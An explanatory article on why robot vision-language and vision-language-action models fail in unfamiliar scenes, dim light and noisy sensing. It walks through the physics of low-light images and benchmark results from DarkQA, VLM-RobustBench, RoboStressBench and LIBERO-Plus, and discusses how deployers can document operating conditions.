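# How vision-language models in robots fail in unfamiliar scenes, dim light and noisy sensing, and how to document those limits

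## How these robots turn images and instructions into movement

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. Training on pictures and writing from the web lets it match the words "red cup" to a red cup in a photograph. Since 2023, robotics companies have built such models into robot arms, humanoids and wheeled machines. In some robots, the VLM produces a plan that other software carries out. For others, engineers train the VLM further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs the movements itself. A model trained this way is called a vision-language-action model (VLA).

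Robots of both kinds can act on requests that no engineer programmed, but their success rate (the share of trials in which they complete the task) can drop steeply when the surroundings change. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes systems that score almost perfectly on a standard benchmark and then fail after small changes to the scene. Unfamiliar rooms, dim light, noisy sensors and vague requests cause problems in different ways, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

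### A model that plans and a model that moves

PaLM-E, which Google announced in March 2023, is an early example of a VLM that only plans. It wrote commands such as "move the blue block to the left", and a smaller model on the robot turned each command into motion. The journalist Timothy B. Lee writes in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026) that the robots of the time could not carry enough computing power for PaLM-E, so it ran in the cloud.

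Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose Google model, does a similar job today. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) includes the prompt for a task in which an arm sets a fallen mug upright and puts a crumpled napkin inside. The prompt comes with a picture from a camera on the arm's wrist, overlaid with a numbered grid of two-centimetre squares, and a list of commands that Argon may write, such as one that closes the gripper at given coordinates. Argon reads the coordinates off the grid and writes the command, the control software moves the arm, and Argon receives a new picture. The prompt includes an instruction to take another picture and try again if the software reports a failed grasp.

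A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs the robot's movements directly, without first writing a command. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, the first model to be called a VLA. In an example Lee gives, Google sent RT-2 a camera image and asked what action the robot should take to "move coke can to Taylor Swift". RT-2 output "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Seven of those numbers set the gripper's position, its rotation and how far it opened. The arm moved a few inches, RT-2 received the same question with a new image, and the cycle repeated, often dozens of times for one task. RT-2 had learned to associate Taylor Swift's name with her picture from the web, since no robot recording contained her.

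Many newer systems combine the designs. NVIDIA (2026) describes its GR00T N1.7 as having a VLM part that turns images and words into high-level action tokens and a motor part that turns those tokens and the live joint positions into precise commands. Google DeepMind uses a complete VLM to direct a complete VLA. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London. The VLM checks the weather forecast and writes steps such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", and the VLA breaks each step into movements a few seconds long. After a failure, investigators can use the written steps to tell whether the plan was wrong or the hand missed, which is harder when a VLA outputs only movements.

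Most of the leading systems date from 2026. In April, Physical Intelligence published the VLA π0.7 and NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7. Qwen-VLA, a single model for handling objects and for navigation, followed in May. On 30 July, Google DeepMind introduced the Gemini Robotics 2 family, which consists of a VLA, a planning VLM and a smaller VLA that runs on the robot (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Gemini Robotics 2.5 came out on 10 November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA. Gemini 4 Argon (October) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (November) plan and write control code. NVIDIA has also previewed GR00T N2, a successor to GR00T N1.7 that belongs to a related family of models, which predict future video along with actions.

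### One instruction, from pixels to motors

Suppose a kitchen robot with a VLA receives the instruction "put the red cup in the sink".

The camera records the scene as a grid of pixels, each with a brightness value for red, green and blue. Glare, a smeared lens, too little light or sensor noise (random variation in the sensor's readings) can introduce errors at this stage. Later stages can only estimate what the camera failed to record.

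Next, the model converts the image into tokens, the units it processes. In most VLAs, a separate network called the vision encoder compresses the image into a list of feature vectors. According to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), a Chinese news report on a VLA without such an encoder, this compression can discard edges, local shape and depth, which a gripper needs to close on the rim of a cup. A model may therefore identify the cup correctly but misjudge its position by a centimetre.

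The words become tokens too. A common method, which *ELMO* (2026) summarises, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pairs that most often occur side by side, so that a frequent word like "cup" ends up as one unit. This step preserves typed text exactly, but speech must first go through a recogniser, which may mistranscribe "cup" as "cap". Matching "the red cup" to the right region of the image is harder, and the model can select a red bowl instead.

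The robot's own state, meaning its joint angles and how far the gripper is open, is a third input that users seldom think about. If a shoulder sensor is wrong by one degree, the hand of an arm with a 70-centimetre reach is about 1.2 centimetres from its calculated position.

The model uses these inputs to compute an action chunk, a short series of future movements that the robot carries out before it queries the model again. Kadam and Parsa write this as π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ), where π is the model, Aₜ is a chunk of H actions, and Iₜ, ℓₜ and qₜ are the images, the instruction and the robot's state at time t. Most VLAs use only the current moment as input, so if the gripper blocks the camera's view of a cup, the cup is missing from the input. A model can also fail when several movements would work. For example, if the hand can pass a kettle on the left or the right, a model that averages the two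 routes moves the hand into the kettle. Many current VLAs avoid this by generating a chunk from random noise and refining it in steps, a method that can represent several valid routes without averaging them.

Finally, the motors execute the chunk. GR00T N1, an earlier model in NVIDIA's line, computes 16 actions in about 64 milliseconds and issues them at 120 per second, so each chunk lasts about 0.13 seconds. RT-2 computed actions only one to three times a second, so it reacted far more slowly. If a child moves the cup while a chunk is running, the arm continues towards the old place until a new chunk takes effect. When the model runs in a data centre, sending data to and from the robot adds delay. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that some early customers of its hosted service had trouble with their network connections.

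### What "out of distribution" means

An input here is the combination of image, instruction and robot state. Training inputs come from a probability distribution P, which reflects the kitchens, cups, camera positions and phrasings in the recordings. Inputs during deployment come from a distribution Q. Deployment is out of distribution when Q differs from P. Engineers also use the term more loosely for a single input when P would hardly ever produce one like it.

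Every scene is unfamiliar in the literal sense, since no two kitchens are alike. The difference matters when it can change how well the robot works. For example, a model trained only on recordings from houses might be shown a red cup in a ship's galley with steel walls, brightly lit and in plain view. The image contains everything the task requires, but the setting is unfamiliar. The instruction or the required movement can also be unfamiliar, so the Gemini Robotics Team tests separately for changes in appearance (including lighting), instruction and required action, and then tests new tasks in new environments, where all of these change at once.

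How much a given shift in conditions lowers performance depends on how the model was trained. DoNews reports a simulated test in which the NEO-VLA model moves from clean scenes to randomised ones. The model succeeded in 10.7% of trials when researchers had fine-tuned it on robot actions alone, and in 69.4% when they had also included image-and-text understanding data. Physical Intelligence found that recordings from other robots and environments helped its earlier model, π0.5, in homes that were not in its training data, while web data mainly helped with new objects.

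A deployer can rarely check which conditions P covers. Of the 43 works on robot manipulation that Kadam and Parsa examined, only 16 give a single count of their robot recordings, and a count contains no information about lighting.

People often use "out of distribution" for three other problems, each of which can occur in a perfectly familiar kitchen.

A degraded input has lost information that the task needs. For example, a blue cup under a lamp that emits only red light reflects almost none of it, so the camera records a dark object. A black cup in the same place would give practically the same pixels, so a robot told to "bring me the blue cup" can't tell from the image which cup it is seeing. Even a model trained for years on images from red-lit rooms could only guess. If the lamp is merely reddish, some blue light remains and the two cups produce different pixels. The problem is then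 unfamiliar appearance, which suitable training data can reduce. Darkness can also remove information, because a short exposure collects few photons and their random arrival can hide the difference between two surfaces. When the information is gone, the robot needs a better lamp or another sensor.

An instruction is ambiguous when it has several reasonable readings. If there are two red cups on the counter, "put the red cup in the sink" is ambiguous however sharp the image is. The robot can find out which cup the user meant by asking, but not from more pictures of cups.

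Robots can also fail at a familiar task because it is hard. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Gemini Robotics 2.5 takes a hanging cup down and sets it on a table in 75% of trials, up from 29% for a baseline model. Without knowing what was in the training data, one cannot tell whether the remaining failures came from awkward handling or an unfamiliar scene. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 is a clearer case because the company trained it for specific jobs, such as making espresso and folding laundry, using demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. On the hardest of these jobs, the failure rate fell by roughly half, so many failures remained even after practice.

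### Why small errors grow

VLAs learn mostly by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, and training adjusts the model until it reproduces the person's movements. Competent operators rarely leave the gripper two centimetres to the left of the cup, so the recordings contain few images of that position or of how to recover from it. If the model moves the gripper there, its next movement is more likely to be wrong, which makes the following camera image even less familiar. The robot can therefore leave its training distribution through its own errors, even when nobody has changed the scene.

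Even without this effect, small failure rates at each step add up over a long task. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. To finish 99% of such tasks, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time.

The assumption that errors are independent is optimistic. If a slip halfway through a 20-step task lowers the success rate of each of the last ten steps to 90%, the chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.90¹⁰, or roughly 32%. Independent errors at 1% per step produce an average of 0.2 wrong steps in a 20-step task, but if one error makes every later step wrong, the average is about 2. As long as errors are rare, that average grows with the square of the task's length, so a task twice as long has about four times as many wrong steps.

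Recovering from failed steps raises the success rate. If half of the failed steps succeed on a second try, the rate per step rises to 99.5% and the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time, provided that something detects the failure. Developers also try to prevent the drift. Action chunks help by reducing the number of decisions. A robot needs only 20 computations to make 320 movements in chunks of 16, though it goes longer without a fresh image. *Coarse-to-Control* (2026) has the model plan a rough path before it computes the exact movements, and its largest gains come on long tasks with several stages.

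### Developer, deployer, user

The developer builds the model, the deployer puts the robot into service, and the user works or lives with the robot. For example, Physical Intelligence has shown a wheel loader in Utah filling dump trucks with nobody in the cab. Physical Intelligence is the developer, the machinery company Actor is the deployer, and anyone who works around the loader is a user, even if they never give it instructions.

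The roles of developer and deployer can overlap. Companies that use Physical Intelligence's service upload their own recordings, fine-tune a model on its computers and run the result on their robots. The deployer's recordings become part of the training data, while the developer holds the rest, so neither may have a full description of it. Physical Intelligence also plans to update the underlying models rapidly. Updates can improve a robot, but a success rate measured on the old model may not hold for the new one.

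A deployer can state the robot's operating conditions, which are the places, light levels, tasks and instructions for which someone has tested the robot and in which the deployer intends it to work. In driving, the term is "operational design domain". Operating conditions may be much narrower than the training data, since a model trained on data from a hundred homes may have been tested in only one. For the robot with the red cup, the conditions might be this kitchen, ceiling lights on, cups upright on the counter, and requests that name one object and one place. The last condition excludes the request that could mean either of two red cups. "Ceiling lights on" doesn't specify a light level at which the robot should stop.

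## Recognising objects in dark rooms: the DarkQA test

"Ceiling lights on" does not specify how dark a room can get before a robot's model stops recognising what is in it. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing VLMs the same indoor scenes at six light levels, from normal brightness down to 1/512 of it. At the darkest levels, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. Part of the cause is physical, and we can calculate how much with simple arithmetic.

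### What darkness removes from an image

Photographers measure exposure in steps of exposure value (EV). Each step down halves the light the camera records, so a loss of 2 EV leaves a quarter of it and a loss of 9 EV leaves 1/512.

Photons arrive at the sensor at random moments, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, the count in any one exposure varies around N with a standard deviation of √N. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the signal divided by its typical random variation, is therefore N/√N, or √N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a ratio of 100, so its brightness is typically off by 1%. After a loss of 9 EV, the same pixel collects about 19.5 photons. Its ratio drops to about 4.4 and its brightness is typically off by about 23%, which is enough to hide the difference between a grey cup and a slightly darker table.

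The camera's electronics also add errors. Read noise enters when the sensor converts its charge into a number, and it stays the same size however little light there is. If each photon produces one electron and the read noise is σ electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio for N photons becomes N/√(N + σ²). *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a sensor with σ = 3. Read noise makes practically no difference at 10,000 photons, but at 19.5 photons it lowers the ratio from 4.4 to 3.7. Row noise shifts all the pixels in a line together and produces stripes. Quantization noise comes from rounding each reading to a whole number, which matters little when readings are in the thousands but a lot when they are close to zero.

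The table applies this arithmetic to DarkQA's light levels, for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons in normal light.

| Level | Loss in EV | Light left | Photons | Ratio, photon noise only | Ratio with read noise (σ = 3) | Stored value of white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0 | all | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 255 |
| L1 | 2 | 1/4 | 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 136 |
| L2 | 4 | 1/16 | 625 | 25 | 25 | 72 |
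| L3 | 6 | 1/64 | 156 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 39 |
| L4 | 7.5 | 1/181 | 55 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 24 |
| L5 | 9 | 1/512 | 19.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 15 |

The last column concerns a loss that occurs even without noise. Ordinary image files store each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, on a scale that gives more of those numbers to dark tones (the stored value is roughly 255 times the light raised to the power 1/2.2). At L5, a white wall has the value 15, so everything in the room must fit into 16 shades per colour. Multiplying the values afterwards brightens the picture but doesn't restore the missing shades, and it amplifies the noise as much as the signal.

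These ratios apply to single pixels. Averaging over a patch of 100 pixels raises the ratio for photon noise tenfold, so the outline of a bed can remain visible in an image where a cup handle doesn't. Averaging along a row doesn't reduce row noise, because every pixel in the row has the same error.

### How DarkQA works

Park and colleagues started from 52 scenes in HM3D-Sem, a collection of 3D indoor environments with labelled objects, because photographing thousands of real rooms from exactly the same position, once lit and once dark, is slow and expensive. A person steered a virtual camera through each scene while a program saved frames at regular intervals, 3,911 in total.

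Another program wrote about 9,400 questions from the labels and depth data, so no language model was involved in writing them. The questions are of five types:

- what kind of room the picture shows
- whether the room suits a purpose ("I want to sleep, is this room suitable for this?")
- whether an object is present ("Is there a cushion in the image?")
- what an object is like, such as its colour
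- which object is closest to the camera

The program skipped cases without a clear answer. For example, it asked about the closest object only if the frame contained at least two suitable objects and the nearest was closer than the next by a minimum distance. People then checked a sample of the results for errors. For each question, the model must pick exactly one answer from a fixed list. Since the lists differ in length, random guessing scores 33.35% overall.

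For each darkness level, Park and colleagues made two versions of every frame. They only dimmed the first. For the second, they converted the frame back into an estimate of the sensor's raw data, added photon, read, row and quantization noise, and processed the result into a normal picture, as a camera would. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of dimness from the effect of noise.

To create photon noise, the simulation cuts the light by a factor of 100 to 300, adds random variation and amplifies the result back. It then dims the picture to the intended level. Park and colleagues say the noise depends on the light level, but they give this one range for every level. The mildly dark pictures may therefore be grainier than those from a real camera that has lost only 2 EV.

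The researchers also checked the simulation against real photographs. They used an existing collection of paired indoor pictures, one in normal light and one in low light, taken with an Intel RealSense D435i depth camera. They darkened each normal picture artificially and compared it with its real low-light partner. Compared with dimming alone, adding noise improved a standard measure of pixel similarity only slightly, from 25.39 to 26.06 decibels. It brought the noise pattern much closer to that of the real pictures, reducing the statistical distance between them (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) from 14.8 to 3.3. These results support the realism of the simulated images for one camera, but they don't establish that a model would score the same on real dark photographs, since the check didn't involve asking a model questions.

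### Near chance at the darkest levels

Park and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and six open VLMs from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters. All seven lost accuracy in broadly similar patterns as the pictures got darker, though GPT-4o scored highest at every light level. At L4 and L5, accuracies of around 30–35% were no better than guessing.

A stricter comparison is with GPT-4, which received the question and the possible answers but no picture. It can do better than chance because homes are predictable, so some answers are more likely than others. At L5, some of the VLMs scored lower with the dark picture than GPT-4 did without one.

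Much of this comes from questions about room type, where accuracy fell below the text-only baseline at L5, and colour, where it did so at both L4 and L5. Colour may fail early because it depends on small differences between the red, green and blue readings, which are lost to noise and rounding before large shapes are. Park and colleagues compare this loss to human night vision, which relies on cells in the eye that respond to brightness and hardly distinguish colours.

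Dimming alone reduced accuracy, and noise reduced it further. The two problems call for different remedies. At L1, a dimmed picture without noise still has more than half of its 256 shades, so a model that fails on it is mostly struggling with an unfamiliar appearance, and training on dim pictures could help. Training can't restore detail hidden by noise, as with the blue cup under red light. A longer exposure can recover some of that detail, but it blurs anything that moves.

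### Missed objects and the answer "black"

Park and colleagues analysed the errors of one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, in detail. When asked at L5 whether an object was present, it missed 89.36% of the objects that were there but reported an absent object in only 4.96% of cases. This difference is the most useful result for anyone deploying a robot.

A program that always answered "no" would raise no false alarms, so this model's low rate of them doesn't show that it is cautious. If objects were present in half of the questions, the model would be right about 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. If there is a 50% chance that a bag is lying on the floor, a "no" from the model lowers that chance only to about 48%. A "yes" raises it to about 68%, but the model rarely gives one.

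The type of error matters for a robot. A false alarm makes it stop or steer around nothing, while a missed object can lead it to drive into a bag or report that a room is empty when it isn't.

On questions with more than two possible answers, the model overused one answer. At L5, 87.7% of its answers about colour were "black", although only 15.0% of the objects were black. It called the room a "living room" in 67.0% of cases, when the true share was 32.4%. The "black" answers are understandable because the stored pixels of a red sofa at L5 are close to black, but the question is about the sofa itself, so the model needs to allow for the dim light. The "living room" mistake probably has a different cause. Living rooms were common in the test, and a model with little visual information may default to common answers.

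Answer collapse is easy to overlook in use because each answer is fluent and plausible by itself. It only becomes visible across many answers, so a deployer can look for it by asking the model about a varied set of known objects in the dark and counting how often it gives each answer. These figures come from a single model, and other models may collapse onto different answers or fail in another way.

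### Brightening the picture first

One remedy is low-light image enhancement, in which a separate neural network, trained to turn dark photographs into bright, clean ones, processes the picture before the model receives it. Park and colleagues tried four such networks. One of them, DarkIR, clearly raised accuracy at L4 and L5 but lowered it at L1 to L3. Enhancement never restored accuracy to its level on well-lit pictures.

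Their explanation is that enhancement networks may work well at some levels of darkness and badly at others. In a moderately dark picture, the VLM could still use much of the original detail, which the network may smooth away, and the network may also shift the colours. An L5 picture has less detail to lose. A robot that brightens every picture would therefore do better in a nearly black living room but worse in one with ordinary evening light. Enhancing pictures only below a measured light level would make more sense, but the right threshold depends on the camera, the enhancement network and the VLM, so someone has to measure it for the combination in use.

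Removing noise can correct some wrong answers. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly on a clean picture but wrongly on a degraded one. They replaced some of the model's internal image tokens with those from the clean picture and checked whether the right answer returned. In four models with vision encoders, replacing the 12 to 23 most influential tokens recovered half of what replacing all of them did. Achieving the same recovery with randomly chosen tokens took four to fifteen times as many. Damage to a few small parts of an otherwise adequate picture can therefore cause a wrong answer.

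A robot has no clean picture to copy from, so the researchers also tried Restormer, a network that removes noise. It recovered 57% of the answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 70% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Both figures somewhat overstate its benefit, because they count only questions where clean tokens had already corrected the answer and leave out any correct answers that denoising made wrong. The pictures in this experiment were also noisy but not dark.

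### People did worse on the same dark pictures

Park and colleagues also used OpenEQA, an existing test in which a model receives a series of pictures from a walk through a building and answers questions in its own words. They darkened the pictures, changed nothing else and gave the test to GPT-4o. People answered questions about darkened pictures from 32 of the scenes. A language model graded the answers.

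| | L0 | L2 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| People | 85.1% | 74.2% | 50.7% |

GPT-4o lost about 8 points between L0 and L4, while people lost more than 34. By L4, the model was 16 points ahead. VLMs are therefore not always worse than people on dark pictures, and the "near chance" result applies to particular models and questions.

The people looked at dark pictures on a screen, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o sees better than a person in a dark room. In the pictures, a white wall at L4 has a value of about 24 out of 255, and differences between such values are very hard to see on a screen. A VLM receives the values as numbers, so it can still use a difference of two or three shades. In the actual room, a person's eyes would adapt over several minutes, and the person could walk closer or find the light switch.

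GPT-4o may also have guessed well, since questions about homes often have a likely answer. A text-only score on the same questions would show how much guessing contributed, but the comparison doesn't include one. A series of pictures also gives a model several chances to see an object from a good angle. For deployers, the human result suggests that a person who checks the robot's camera feed on a monitor may be a poor judge of what the model can still recognise.

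### Darkness compared with other distortions

Pictures can be degraded in many ways besides darkness. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of distortion, most at three strengths, to the pictures in two existing question sets. The results below are for nine VLMs on MMBench, the set in which answers depend more on the picture. The models answered between 85% and 91% of its questions correctly when the pictures were undistorted.

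| Distortion | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Enlarging the picture sixfold | 26–34, depending on the model |
| Strong warping, as if on a rubber sheet | 23–29, depending on the model |
| Turning the picture upside down | 10.3 on average |
| Mild blur, as if through textured glass | 8.1 on average |
| Strong photon noise | 5–13, depending on the model family |
| Dimming to a tenth of the brightness | 1.6 on average |

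Dimming causes little loss here, while mild glass blur, which a person would hardly mind, causes five times as much. Saxena and colleagues hypothesise that this is because vision encoders cut the picture into small patches, and warping or resampling changes the pattern inside each patch, whereas dimming leaves the edges where they were. Turning a picture upside down removes no information, so most of the loss it causes must come from unfamiliarity, and perhaps some from questions about position, whose correct answer changes when the picture is flipped.

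The small loss from dimming seems to contradict DarkQA, but two differences between the tests may explain it. DarkQA's worst results come from pictures with simulated sensor noise, and Saxena and colleagues also found that photon noise did far more damage than dimming. DarkQA also asks about things that dimming affects directly, such as colour. The amount of dimming probably doesn't explain the contradiction. If the factor of a tenth applies to the stored pixel values, as in most image software, it equals a loss of about 7.3 EV, nearly the same as DarkQA's L4. The choice of models doesn't explain it either, since both tests include Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Because a real dark picture is noisy as well as dim, a good score for "robustness to brightness changes" is weak evidence of how well a robot will cope at night.

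*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on difficulties that a robot would meet in a physical scene. Its 7,183 examples cover 16 types of difficulty, including transparent objects, reflections, clutter, unusual camera angles and pictures that are too dark overall. Some examples are existing or new photographs, and for others the researchers used an image-editing model to add the difficulty. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions or mark the place or object that an instruction referred to.

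None of the 16 VLMs did well. The best, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reached 58.1%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, which are more recent than any model in DarkQA, reached 46.2% and 44.8%. Stacked objects were the hardest type for most of the models. GPT-5.5 scored 21.8% on them, 26.9% on objects that bend or fold, 31.1% on reflections and 33.1% on clutter. It scored 41.8% on pictures that were too dark overall, which is below its average but well above its scores on those four types. Gemini 3.1 scored 44.3% on dark pictures, about the same as its average.

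Darkness is thus a moderate problem in this test, but the ranking is uncertain because each type of difficulty has its own pictures and questions. A type with many marking tasks will score lower whatever the lighting, because boxes are scored very strictly. Wu and colleagues made a fairer comparison for some examples by asking the same question before and after adding a difficulty. The Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1%, and the Qwen3.5 models from 53.5% to 36.8%, but these figures combine all the types, so they don't isolate the effect of darkness.

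The same researchers tried a more selective version of brightening. Their program identifies the main difficulty in a picture and has an image-editing model correct it, for instance by brightening a dark scene or zooming in on a small object. The VLM receives both the original and the edited picture. This raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 43.2% to 49.0% without further training. The editing took about 150 hours of graphics-processor time, roughly three times as long as evaluating all the open models on the benchmark, so the method is far from ready for a moving robot. Some correct answers also became wrong when the edit changed an important detail.

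### Newer models in a dark building

DarkQA tested models from 2024 and 2025. For the frontier models of late 2026, the best evidence is the study by La Malfa and colleagues, which includes Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, along with eight open models. Each model steers a simulated robot room by room through a home, office, clinic or school during an evacuation alarm, adding the objects it finds to a map. It then chooses the safest room for people to gather in.

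The study uses two levels of darkness, both measured against an office lit at 400 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface). The milder level leaves about 4 lux, a loss of 6.6 EV. The stronger level leaves about 1 lux, a loss of 8.6 EV, which is between DarkQA's L4 and L5. La Malfa and colleagues chose 1 lux because safety codes require at least that much emergency lighting on escape routes, so a robot could well have to work in it.

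The simulated camera amplifies dark pictures up to sixteenfold, as real cameras do, but this does not remove the noise. A white surface that produces 5,000 electrons in a pixel in normal light produces only 12.5 at 1 lux. With read noise of 3 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 2.7. Larger objects still stand out because they cover many pixels. In a set of eight test views, 104 of 117 large objects remained detectable by the researchers' criterion.

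The models recorded far fewer objects in the dark. For the three frontier models, the average share of objects that came clearly into view fell from 65% in normal light to 53% at 1 lux. The share of those visible objects that the models mapped correctly fell from 77% to 46%. Multiplying these averages suggests that the models correctly mapped roughly half of all the objects in a building in normal light, and a quarter at 1 lux. At 4 lux, the share of visible objects mapped correctly fell by only 9 points.

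This resembles the missed objects in DarkQA, but with newer models and a more realistic task. In the stronger darkness, the share of correct entries on the frontier models' maps also fell by 10 percentage points from 76%, but omissions were the larger problem. The results may understate what these models can do because, to limit costs, the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and set it to low for Gemini 4 Argon. The results also come from a simulator in which the robot moves by simple commands, so they don't show how a robot arm would handle objects in such light.

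The models' choice of gathering room, measured against a random choice among the rooms they had entered, was not significantly better or worse in the dark. Checking only the final choice would not have revealed how many objects were missing from the map.

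## Changing the scene around a robot arm: the LIBERO-Plus test

The tests in dark rooms measure what a model recognises, but a model controlling a robot arm also has to turn that into movement. Researchers often measure this ability with LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks, and many VLAs complete more than 90% of them. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ten VLAs on the same tasks after changing the camera position, the lighting or another part of the setup. Success rates fell for every model, in some cases almost to zero.

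### The tasks and the seven perturbations

In LIBERO, a VLA controls a simulated Franka Panda, an arm many research labs use. According to *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), one camera views the scene from outside and another sits on the arm's wrist. A program checks whether the arm has completed the task.

The tasks come in four suites of ten. The spatial suite varies the positions of objects, the object suite varies which object the robot must pick up, and the goal suite sets ten different goals in the same scene. The long suite contains tasks with several stages. Developers typically fine-tune a model on 50 demonstrations of each task and then test it on those same tasks. *Flex-π* (2026), which introduces a robot model of that name, therefore treats LIBERO as a test of how well a model fits its training data. A score of 97% doesn't show how well the model would work with a different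 table.

Fei and colleagues kept the tasks and applied one of seven perturbations:

- the external camera moves up to twice as far away, swings 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees
- the arm starts in a different pose
- a language model rewords the instruction, so that a plate becomes a "flat surface used for holding food"
- the light changes in colour, direction, highlights or shadows
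- new textures cover the walls, the floor or the table
- software adds blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass to the images
- extra objects appear, or the target object stands somewhere else

Fei and colleagues call the blur and fog "sensor noise", but these effects are not random variation in a sensor's readings. The lighting changes aren't graded from bright to dark, so the results don't show how dark a room can get before an arm fails.

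The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models. OpenVLA is an open VLA from 2024, and OpenVLA-OFT is a 2025 revision that computes a whole action chunk at once. Fei and colleagues trained another version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera. π0 is a VLA that Physical Intelligence published in 2024.

| Perturbation | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
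| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Camera | 1.1 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Light | 4.4 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Blur and fog | 19.3 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |

Moving the camera lowered the average success rate of the ten models by 62 percentage points, and changing the starting pose lowered it by 60. Blur and fog lowered it by 40, while changes to the layout, light, instruction and background each lowered it by 23 to 30.

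Moving the camera causes problems for any model that has learned to link positions in the picture to arm movements. If the camera is one metre from a cup, turning the camera 5 degrees shifts the cup in the picture about as far as moving the cup 9 centimetres sideways would. A model that doesn't correct for the turn will reach about 9 centimetres to one side of the cup.

Only some of the perturbations are as modest as Fei and colleagues describe them. Someone who bumps a tripod might turn the camera by 5 degrees, but hardly anyone would swing it 75 degrees around the table by accident. The averages combine small and large changes.

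The figure for π0 with a moved camera is also uncertain. Fei and colleagues later reduced their 14,000 candidate tasks to a final benchmark of 10,030, on which π0 scored 13.8% with a moved camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists that result next to a rerun in which π0 scored 61.0%. The cause of the difference is unclear, but a fault in the released test code may have contributed. According to *Flex-π*, the fault added information about the perturbation to the robot's instruction.

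### The camera on the wrist

Under changed light, OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 4.4%, while OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 97.1% to 85.8%. OpenVLA uses only the external camera, and OpenVLA-OFT also uses the wrist camera.

To find out how much the wrist camera contributes, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. When both images were black, success fell to nearly zero, so the models do depend on camera images. When only the external image was black, three models with a wrist camera still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the tasks. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so the object fills much of its image near the end of a reach, and the edges of the object and the gripper remain visible in most kinds of light. Fei and colleagues conclude that this view largely explains why the models remain stable when the light changes.

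Comparing OpenVLA-OFT with and without its wrist camera is a cleaner test, and it suggests that the camera plays a smaller role. Under changed light, the version without a wrist camera lost 27 points, the version with both cameras lost 11, and OpenVLA lost 72. The wrist camera therefore helps, but most of the gap between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT must have other causes, such as how the two models learn and compute movements. The blackout experiment also imitates a change in light imperfectly, because a new lamp changes the wrist camera's picture too.

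The wrist camera matters more when the external camera moves. In those trials, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. Relying on one camera near the work is risky, though, because a sleeve or a splash of sauce can cover the lens. The blackout experiment had no condition in which only the wrist image was black, so it doesn't show how much worse the models would perform.

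### Objects in unexpected places

Fei and colleagues tested the two parts of the layout perturbation separately. When they added objects to the scene, success fell only slightly for five of the models, including π0. Success dropped sharply when they moved the target object. They conclude that the models had memorised where the target usually is instead of learning to recognise it.

Memorised object positions would explain both results. If a can of soup stands in roughly the same place in every demonstration, a model can complete the task by moving the hand there and closing the gripper. Adding a few objects elsewhere would make no difference, but moving the can ten centimetres would make the gripper miss.

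Another possible explanation is that moving an object changes the movement the task requires, so a model might locate the can correctly and still fail to produce a reach it has never practised. The drop in success doesn't show which explanation is correct.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) provides some evidence that robot training can weaken a model's response to where objects are. It compares three of Physical Intelligence's VLAs with PaliGemma, the VLM all three are built on. PaliGemma, which had no robot training, shifted towards a moved object, but only one of the three VLAs, π0.5, showed a similar shift.

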